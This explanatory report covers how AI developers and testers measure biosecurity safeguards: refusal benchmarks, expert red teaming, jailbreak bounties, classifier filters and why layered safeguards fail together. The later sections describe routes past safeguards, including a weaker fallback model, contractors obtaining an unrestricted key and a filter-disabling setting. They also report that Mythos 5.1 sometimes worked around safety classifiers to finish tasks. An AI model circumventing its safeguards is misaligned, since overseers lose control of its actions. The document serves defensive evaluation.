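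Trained people vary widely in what they know, so a trial comparing two groups of them would need many participants to separate the model's effect from differences in skill. Researchers could reduce the number by having each person do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in a random order. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this design with their ten novices. The design is harder to use in a laboratory, where each task may take weeks and people carry over what they learned from the first to the second.

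Time is the other obstacle. Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 hours of work in total. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. By then, the models most participants had mainly used were out of date, because GPT-5 arrived only in the final weeks of the trial. Release decisions therefore have to rely on older trials, quicker written exercises and expert opinion.

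### Asking experts to judge

In expert red teaming, specialists work with a model on weapons-related problems and report how useful it was. They can ask about whatever worries them most and follow up on interesting answers, which a fixed question set doesn't allow. They can also judge whether an idea is new and whether it would work. This matters most for CB-2, because few people other than leading specialists could recognise a world-class answer.

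Anthropic asks its experts to rate uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings can be used to compare models, but they are less precise than they look. Two experts may mean different things by a 2, and the gap between 1 and 2 may not represent the same amount of help as the gap between 3 and 4. An average can also hide important disagreement between experts. Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as 0, 2 and 4, but in the second case one expert thinks the model is no help at all and another thinks it is extremely helpful.

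The panels are small enough that differences between individual experts can affect the result. Only three chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1, and they disagreed about how much uplift it gave. They may have tried different problems, had different skill in using the model, or applied different standards. A panel of three is too small to show why they disagreed, and replacing one member could have changed the majority view.

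Agreement in such a small panel isn't strong evidence either. Suppose half of all qualified chemists would say a model gives serious help. Three chosen at random would all give the same answer a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), and half of those unanimous panels would say the model doesn't give serious help. When experts disagree, finding out what the most worried one saw is probably more useful than averaging their answers. If that person got the model to do something alarming, the others' failure to do so is only weak reassurance.

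For Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also ran 16-hour team exercises. That gives teams time to make mistakes and recover from them, so the exercises are more like a real project than a short session of questions. They also cover abilities that matter for CB-2 but are mostly missed by question sets, such as choosing between approaches and noticing that a plan has a basic flaw.

Sixteen hours is only about two working days, whereas developing a weapon might take months or years. A model that helps for two days might become less helpful on a longer project, perhaps because small errors accumulate. It might also become more useful as a team learns what to ask it. The exercises end in written work, so they share the main weakness of the written trials, which is that no one tests whether the plan would work in a laboratory.

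The graders' estimates of time saved are also less reliable than a trial result. In the exercise that Mowshowitz criticised for having no stated pass mark, their estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.8 times that for Opus 5.5, but both relied on guesses about how long people would take without a model. Anthropic could check these guesses by timing how long similar teams with only the internet take to produce work of the same quality on the same problem. Even a few such teams would show whether the guesses were roughly right or several times too high or too low.

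## Testing whether a model refuses hazardous requests

Once testers know how much help a model could give, they count how often it declines hazardous requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The hardest parts are choosing the requests and deciding what counts as a refusal.

### Writing the requests

SecureBio built BioTIER, one of the most detailed tests for biology. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 requests by hand (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). Experts then reviewed the requests in three rounds and kept only those they agreed on. The team also used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and wrote more requests to fill them.

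| Set | Requests | What SecureBio thinks a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | 249 | Refuse everyone except specially vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the general public but help verified researchers |
| Harmless biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

The dual-use requests are difficult because the right response depends on who is asking, which a model often can't determine. BioTIER scores every model as if it were serving the general public. A model whose developer deliberately allows more dual-use research will therefore score lower, even if it is behaving as intended.

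Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless set cover safe questions close to a dangerous subject, such as questions about facts that are already common knowledge. Without such questions, a model could get full marks by refusing whenever a dangerous pathogen came up. The writers also varied the tone, length and directness of the requests so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

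The harmless requests still tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones, so a model might be responding partly to style. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, controls for style with 47 groups of three requests, each containing a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version of the same task with the same framing. If a model refuses only the dual-use version, it is probably responding to the risk rather than the wording.

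### Single questions, conversations and agent tasks

The simplest way to run the test is to send each request with no earlier conversation and no tools. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers this way, sending every request ten times because a model may refuse on one attempt and answer on the next. This method is easy enough to repeat whenever a new model comes out, but it doesn't resemble how people use chatbots.

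OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI also runs automated attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. It kept these attackers out of training; otherwise, a good result might show only that the model had learned to recognise them.

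When testing agents, testers have to check what the model does as well as what it writes, because a refusal is no use if the model has already carried out the harmful step. Marshall and colleagues describe one agent test that combines 61 routine research tasks with 46 that look routine but conceal a biological hazard, which the model has to notice as it works.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which reports on that test, shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model noticed the hazard. In one group of results, filters outside the model caused two-thirds of the refusals by blocking the request before the model could decide. Among the decisions the models made, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused only 13% of the hazardous tasks in a direct version of the test and 14.5–19.6% in another. LatchBio calls these figures preliminary because the filters left so few decisions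 to study.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

BioTIER collects 5,420 answers from each model, so other models do most of the grading. If the developer's system reports that it blocked a request, the program records a refusal. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vote on whether the answer contains the specific thing the user asked for.

The graders count a response as an answer even if it is partial or includes a warning or disclaimer. They count a response that gives only general background as a refusal. The program also records a refusal when the model returns nothing at all, not even its reasoning, so some recorded refusals could be technical faults.

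The three graders agreed on about 96% of the answers they judged, and Marshall and colleagues found similar agreement between models and people. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing a model that refuses 60% of requests with one that refuses 90%, but grading errors matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a model answers 10 of 1,000 hazardous requests, and a grader labels 98% of responses correctly. The grader would correctly label nearly all 10 failures but would mislabel about 20 of the 990 refusals as answers. The reported failure rate would be about 3%, three times the true rate.

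Testers can fix most of this by having a person read every response that the grader marks as a failure. Finding failures that the grader missed takes more work, because someone also has to read a sample of the apparent refusals. Reading the sample is necessary even when all three graders agree, since they may make the same mistake.

SecureBio's virologists also ask models high-risk questions by hand. They can ask far fewer questions than a program can, but they can tell whether an answer is correct and how useful it would be.

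### Safe completions

Refusal training traditionally taught a model to either help or decline based on the request. This works badly when the request doesn't reveal the user's purpose. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI adopted a method called safe completions, which focuses on the safety of the answer instead. The model is trained to help as far as is safe. It might explain a general principle, leave out the details that would make the answer usable for harm, and suggest a safer alternative.

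*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains models by penalising unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewarding helpful ones, including those that help only indirectly. A slightly too detailed answer therefore receives a smaller penalty than a seriously dangerous one. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5 was safer than the older o3 on dual-use requests and much more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe.

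As a result, OpenAI's main figure is now the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A model could score 100% while refusing almost no requests, so this rate isn't comparable with a refusal rate. A partial answer that OpenAI considers safe may count as a failure on BioTIER because it contains some of what the user asked for.

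BioTIER counts a response that gives only general background as a refusal, so the model earns credit if the request was hazardous and loses credit if it was harmless.

An answer that looks safe can still help with something unsafe. The unfiltered early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests on SecureBio's DNA-screening task. It sometimes replaced the hazardous input with a harmless one and continued to help. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but points out that the same help could work for a harmful input. A grader who only checked the answer for dangerous content could miss this risk.

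### Reading the two rates together

Testers report both how often a model refuses hazardous requests and how often it answers harmless ones. A model could score 100% on the first measure by refusing everything, or on the second by answering everything, without being any good.

SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release in June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests, but this makes some of them considerably less useful to ordinary users. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives newer results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7.

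| Model and date of test | Hazardous requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Difference between the two refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spring or summer 2026 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 73 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after June release | 66% | 99% | 65 points |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% | About 86 points |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 97–99% | About 78 points |
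| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | About 99% | 37.3% | 36 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | About 99% | 56.7% | 56 points |

The last column is the share of hazardous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. Applied Scientific Intelligence, where Brkic and colleagues work, ranks models on RefusalBench by this measure, which statisticians call Youden's J. A model that refuses everything scores zero. But the measure gives equal weight to a percentage point of harmless requests refused and a percentage point of hazardous requests answered, and few people would agree with that for biological weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5, though it answered about a third of the hazardous requests and Opus 5.5 answered about 1%.

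The practical effect of the two rates depends on how many hazardous and harmless requests a model gets. Suppose a million biology questions include 100 hazardous ones. At the November rates, Opus 5.5 would answer one of the 100 and refuse about 433,000 harmless questions. GPT-5.6 Sol would answer 34 hazardous questions and refuse about 10,000 harmless ones. Both over-refusal figures are probably too high, because most real questions are further from hazardous topics than many of BioTIER's. Whether Opus 5.5's extra refusals are worth it depends on how much harm GPT-5.6 Sol's 33 additional answers could do, which a refusal test doesn't measure.

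The trade-off isn't fixed, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of hazardous requests in May and 73.5% in July, while answering about the same number of harmless ones. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio attributes most over-refusal to models misjudging requests close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous, and thinks a clearer definition of dangerous knowledge would reduce it. It also described over-refusal as a problem for only a minority of models, and the one that answered the fewest harmless requests still answered about 75% of them. A few months later, Opus 5.5 answered well under 75%.

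### What the 66% could mean

BioTIER's refusal score combines the catastrophic and dual-use sets. If SecureBio calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 66% this way, as it does in its published comparisons, the model refused about 263 of 398 requests. It could have refused all 249 catastrophic requests and only 14 of the 149 dual-use ones, or all the dual-use requests and only 114 (46%) of the catastrophic ones. Most people would find the first result fairly reassuring and the second alarming. Separate scores for the two sets would show how many catastrophic requests the model refused.

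A model's rank can also mislead, because it depends on which other models are in the comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam, another recent model, a BioTIER refusal score of 64.6%. That is slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 66%, but it is the second highest of the 13 models in the report because few of them refuse often.

Results also depend on when a model is tested. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test in July on four models they had first tested in May, GPT-5.5 dropped from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. The requests and grading were the same, so the most likely explanation is that developers had changed their safeguards. A ten-point difference between two models may therefore mean little if they were tested two months apart.

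### What the developers' own tests add

In OpenAI's tests with difficult conversations based on real use, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of this improvement may come from how OpenAI chooses its tests. It built the difficult conversations around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it generated its fixed set of jailbreaks by attacking earlier models. Older models are therefore bound to look weak on both. OpenAI acknowledges this for the jailbreak set. A fairer comparison would also test both the old and new models on attacks developed against the new one.

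Newer models don't always resist jailbreaks better than older ones. Mowshowitz relays that OpenAI noticed both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant and had to adjust their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

Anthropic has been trying to reduce over-refusal. SecureBio quotes the company's November system card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic states that it has "continued to reduce false positives" in its classifiers since Fable 5.1. SecureBio's results for Opus 5.5 are consistent with this. The share of harmless requests that the model answered rose by 19 percentage points in a week, while its refusals of hazardous requests barely changed, so the filters became more accurate on these requests. Anthropic's earlier figure of 85% fewer interventions did not measure both rates.

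### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 independent hazardous requests and it refuses all of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could still be about 1%.

To see why, assume that the true failure rate is exactly 1%. The model then has a 0.99 chance of refusing any one request. The chance that it refuses all 300 is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. A model that fails once in every hundred requests would therefore pass this test about one time in twenty. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of a clean result would be only about 0.2%, so the test gives much stronger evidence against a rate that high.

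The same reasoning works for any number of requests. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tester sends *n* requests, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 requests it gives 3/300, or 1%.

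| Independent requests, all refused | Highest failure rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a tester would see no failures at most about 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that failures are ten times rarer takes ten times as many requests.

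Repeating the same requests is a poor substitute for writing new ones. RefusalBench has 15 requests that every model should refuse, and Brkic and colleagues send each one five times, for 75 answers. If a model refused all 75 and the answers were independent, the 95% upper limit on its rate of complying with such requests would be about 4%. But a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. If it always did, the test would contain only 15 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 18%.

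### Why real users are different

The rule of three assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the model will get. Nobody has a list of all the hazardous requests people might make, so nobody can draw such a sample. Instead, specialists write the questions they think matter, or developers pick difficult cases from past use. If a model refuses all 300 of these requests, that is good evidence that it rarely fails on requests of that kind, but the 1% bound doesn't apply to all the hazardous requests it might get.

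Failures aren't spread evenly across subjects, so a user who wants help with a particular one may find much weaker protection than a model's average refusal rate suggests. In BioTIER's results, the four models that refused most often refused about 95% of hazardous requests overall but answered up to 83% of those on one theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. That theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous requests these four models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request on it.

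People can also retry a request that the model refuses. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The same model has a 5% chance of refusing all 300 attempts in a test, so it could pass the test and still be likely to comply with a persistent user.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A model that refuses a request for a consistent reason may refuse it every time, but people can learn from each refusal and tell others about any weakness they find.

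OpenAI partly deals with this by reporting a worst-case score in its tests with automated attackers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. If a model were safe on 99% of independent attempts, it would pass about 90% of the time against an attacker with 10 attempts, but only 37% of the time against one with 100. Plotting the score against the number of attempts shows how quickly protection weakens, which a single average can't show. The score still reflects real attacks only if the automated attackers are about as resourceful as real ones.

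### What a refusal rate leaves out

Some hazardous projects consist mostly of questions that a student or researcher might also ask. A model could be right to answer each one and still help someone towards a weapon. A test that grades each answer separately will count them all as successes, so it can't detect the problem. Tests with longer conversations or agent tasks cover part of this gap, but they don't help if someone spreads the work over many conversations or accounts. To detect that, developers have to rely on monitoring outside the model.

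Refusal rates also apply only to the languages and formats that testers included. Asking more questions in English, for example, cannot put a limit on the failure rate in an untested language. BioTIER uses single text questions in English. SecureBio plans to add other languages, images and longer conversations, and OpenAI already tests harmful requests that combine text with images.

BioTIER's largest omission may be how harmful each failure is. It records whether a model provided what the user asked for, but not whether the answer was accurate, complete or usable. A model that gives vague or mistaken answers to 5% of hazardous requests would get the same score as one that answers 5% with reliable instructions the user couldn't have found elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound on how much hazardous information a person could get, not as a measure of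 uplift, and are working on a way to grade the quality of answers.

For the same reason, a high refusal rate matters more for a capable model than for a weak one. It matters less if people can get the same help from another model. In the comparison of 52 models, the model that refused least answered 379 of the 398 hazardous requests, and no open-weight model refused more than 47.1% of them. The open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones, so their answers may have been less useful, but BioTIER's yes-or-no scores don't measure how useful the answers were.

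## Testing the filters and access rules around a model

When a model fails to refuse a hazardous request, a filter may still block the answer. Developers also decide who can use the less restricted versions of a model, and they search past conversations for signs of misuse. A refusal rate measured on the model alone doesn't measure these safeguards, so they need separate tests.

Each pair of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models is one model with two sets of safeguards, so if a Mythos user can get help that a Fable user can't, the difference comes from the filters and access rules.

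### One model, several sets of rules

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it planned to offer the same model in three ways.

| Version | Who can use it | Cybersecurity filters | Biology and chemistry filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Approved cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Off | On |
| Trusted access for biology | A small number of approved life-science researchers | On | Off |

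The filters are classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its biology classifier when it loosened the restrictions in August. Staff rewrote the rules on what to allow and restrict, with advice from internal and external experts. They then made new training examples from these rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research.

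When a classifier fires on Fable 5, a weaker fallback model answers instead. The fallback was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and Opus 5 had replaced it by August. Users get more from a weaker model's answer than from a refusal, but this makes the weaker model part of the safeguard. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Presumably the classifiers had passed those requests on as intended, and the attacks then worked on the fallback.

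When the filters flag a customer's request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, so testers have to include this fallback to find out what a user can get. Anthropic's launch tests of the cybersecurity filters left it out and blocked flagged requests instead. The filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the test tasks. This is good evidence about the filters, but it doesn't show how far a customer would have got with Opus 4.8's help.

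Access rules depend on how well a company can check who its users are. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30.

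People can also avoid the checks altogether. Mowshowitz relays that a small number of contractors found a way to get a key to Mythos Preview, which let them talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. A test of the filters' accuracy wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

### Detection and false alarms

A classifier's detection rate is the share of hazardous exchanges it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags. Developers choose how suspicious an exchange has to look before the classifier flags it, so they can usually raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms.

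Anthropic sets Fable's classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past a classifier may reach only harmless material.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of the flagged requests may have been hazardous, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all users, so a few, such as biologists, might have triggered the filters in most of their sessions.

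Anthropic's comparison of the 5.1 models measures more directly how much the safeguards reduce performance. As paddo notes, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two models are otherwise identical, so the gap is a fair estimate of the safeguards' effect on this kind of work.

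Developers can also add a second stage that rechecks the first stage's alerts, but it may discard correct ones. Anthropic uses such a stage when it monitors the AI agents its staff use at work. According to Mowshowitz, it cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the correct alerts. That monitoring looks for misbehaving models rather than weapons work, but a two-stage biological filter could have the same problem. A high detection rate at the first stage would then overstate how much the whole filter catches.

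### How hard the attackers tried

A filter that catches plain requests may still fail against people trying to get past it. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards therefore included attackers with different amounts of time and skill. One outside partner sent single harmful requests, both unmodified and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

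Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short task and could restart or go back whenever the system blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than the company's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were much simpler than a real cyberattack, but Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

The company also ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In its plan for ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic says the most worrying techniques are those that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a subject.

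The rule of three also applies to hours of effort. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one every 333 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 333 hours within a week.

The number of hours spent testing also means little unless we know who did the testing. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing. Mowshowitz concludes from the August risk report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what attackers could do. By the time its models reach the threshold for automated research, Anthropic wants its own red teamers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined.

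Testers searching for universal jailbreaks can also miss narrower ones. The June export order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

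This is a good argument that what the researchers got from Fable 5 added little danger. It is weaker evidence that the bypass itself was minor, because the same method might have produced something worse on another task. Anthropic considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor.

To make such judgements more consistent, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

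- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A claim that testers found no severe jailbreak depends on how severity is scored. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe ones. A narrow jailbreak could still be serious in biology if an attacker has only one problem left to solve.

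Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique. An attacker would try variations, so a good test of the fix should include variations that the engineers didn't use in training. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong.

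### Watching accounts

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so developers also analyse past use. Anthropic's ASL-3 plan includes classifiers that are too slow or expensive to run during a conversation but better at finding jailbreak attempts afterwards. For models in the Mythos class, the company keeps all traffic, including that from business customers, for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Reviewers might still see only part of a project that someone spread over several months.

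Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which involved biology. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A safeguard that considers a user's whole history is more likely to catch such people than a filter is.

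Only one of the published cases involved Fable or Mythos, and it was a case of distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). This is only mildly reassuring, because Fable had been public for only about two months of the period and Anthropic selected the most notable of the cases it had detected.

### Why the failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Anthropic calls its combination of safeguards "defense in depth". Each safeguard has weaknesses, but together they are supposed to make Fable very difficult to misuse. Suppose trained refusals, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss 1% of hazardous requests. If their failures were independent, all three would miss only one hazardous request in a million (0.01³).

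The correct calculation is

P(all three miss) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where A, B and C stand for a miss by each safeguard, and P(B | A) is the chance that the second misses a request that the first has already missed. Multiplying the three overall rates is correct only if a miss by one safeguard makes a miss by the others no more likely.

The model and its two filters are unlikely to fail independently. If the model misclassifies a hazardous request as ordinary research, both filters may do the same. The developer may also have trained all three on similar examples, using the same idea of what counts as hazardous.

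Suppose 1% of hazardous requests are well disguised, and each safeguard misses 90% of these but only 0.1% of the rest. Each safeguard's overall miss rate is still about 1% (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001), so it would look just as good as before when tested separately. But together the safeguards would miss far more requests than they would if their failures were independent.

| Safeguards in use | Missed per million hazardous requests, if failures are independent | Missed per million, if some requests are well disguised |
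|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Two | 100 | About 8,100 |
| Three | 1 | About 7,300 |

In this example, the second and third safeguards add little, because nearly all requests that get past the first are disguised well enough to get past the others. An attacker who disguised every request would succeed about 73% of the time (0.9³).

If testers know only that each of three safeguards misses 1% of harmful requests, they can conclude that all three together miss at most 1%. To get a more precise estimate, they have to send the same requests through the whole system and record what each safeguard would have done, even when an earlier one has blocked the request. They also need requests from attackers trying to defeat all the safeguards at once.

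Safeguards that use different information are less likely to fail together. An identity check, for instance, doesn't depend on how someone words a question. But safeguards often share software, and one wrong setting can turn off several of them.

### Eleven months without the biological filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, describes a failure of this kind. It affected the platforms where Anthropic pays people to talk to its models, compare answers and look for weaknesses, partly to produce training material. The Next Web reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards in May 2025, so the platforms had lacked the filters from the start.

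About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and according to Anthropic many of those vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even ...". Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

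The cause was a setting intended only for Anthropic's internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". This disabled the filters and the later checks together, though each should have been a backup for the other. Anyone looking for a hazardous conversation afterwards would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

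Anthropic eventually did so by having Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other use of the platforms.

Sixty-two is a small number for so much traffic, but the review could have missed some cases. Sonnet 5 looked at what people asked, so it might not have flagged a hazardous project made up of ordinary-looking questions. To check, Anthropic could take the transcripts in which its red teamers are known to have sought hazardous biological help and calculate what share Sonnet 5 flagged. If it flagged nearly all of them, the 62 would be much more reassuring than if it flagged half.

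In February 2026, while the filters were still off on these platforms, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It has now raised that February rating to low, a change that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes to the discovery of the gap. Tests of the filters could have been accurate throughout those months and still given the wrong impression, because they measured how well the filters worked only where they were running.

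Anthropic's main concern is that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. Mowshowitz agrees, and expects that when someone gets past the classifiers, there is a good chance they will have gone around them without a jailbreak. He also cites two other long-running mistakes. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data had the wrong settings for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. Anthropic also ran a test 141,006 times with unintended internet access, and discovered the access only in a later review.

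Smaller differences between set-ups matter too. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the extra safety instructions it receives on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, than without them. A result from the website therefore doesn't apply to a business customer who connects to the model directly and writes different instructions. Models may also get around safeguards themselves. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers to finish a task. These and several related behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

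Developers can check for missing filters fairly easily. They would need a list of every route to the model, including staff tools, contractors' platforms, partners' systems and trusted-access accounts. They could then regularly send through each route a harmless test message that the filter should always flag, and confirm that the system blocks it and that the alert reaches its reviewers. A check like this in May 2025 would probably have found the gap on the feedback platforms within days. It wouldn't measure how well the filters resist a skilled attacker, and it would miss any route missing from the list.

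## The cycle of testing, fixing, releasing and monitoring

When testers find a weakness before release, the developer can fix it and have them test the model again. If someone finds the weakness after release, the developer can still change a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Most models go through this cycle several times. It works well for problems that appear quickly and can still be fixed, but the worst biological harms may not meet those conditions.

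### One model, from first access to release

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra gives dates for most of one cycle, including a repair.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since SecureBio got access |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access to the model | 0 |
| October 30 | SecureBio sends OpenAI its preliminary findings | 4 |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated launch candidates | 11 |
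| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |
| December 2 | SecureBio publishes its findings | 37 |

The weakness appeared in the DNA-screening test. With OpenAI's biological filters off, the early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied another version, which refused every request. The filters blocked every request to the production versions.

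All these versions used the same underlying checkpoint, so the increase from 2.1% to 100% came from a change in safeguards, not in ability. A tester with access only to the production version would have recorded 100% both before and after the repair, and so would have missed the problem.

SecureBio could report the problem after four days partly because it had a finished, automated test and results from earlier models to compare with. On a new test, a score of 2.1% might have meant either that the model was unusually willing or that the requests didn't look hazardous enough. The older models' perfect scores made the first explanation much more likely.

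### What the repair shows

The repair shows that outside testing can change a model before its public release. OpenAI received the preliminary findings 18 days before the launch and needed only a week to supply a version that refused this task even without the filters.

When a model is retested after a fix, the second result is weaker evidence about other hazardous tasks than the first. Once engineers know where a model failed, they can train it to refuse those requests and others like them. The model would then pass the original test whether the training had taught it only to recognise one kind of task or had made it more careful with hazardous biology in general.

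Suppose a repair is equally likely to be broad or narrow. A broad repair passes the original test 99% of the time, and so does a narrow one, because the engineers made it with that failure in mind. A pass then leaves the chance that the repair is broad at 50%, exactly where it started. Now suppose testers use hazardous tasks that the engineers have never seen or heard about, and that a broad repair passes 95% of the time and a narrow one 20%. After a pass, the chance that the repair is broad is

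0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83,

or 83%. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever a narrow repair is less likely to pass the new test than the old one.

The original test is still worth repeating, because it can reveal that a repair has failed altogether. It can also reveal that a new version has lost a protection that earlier ones had, which is how SecureBio caught this fault. Software engineers call this regression testing. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks from previous rounds and with new attacks from its latest automated attackers. The old jailbreaks show whether past repairs have held, and the new attacks are more likely to find weaknesses that nobody has repaired.

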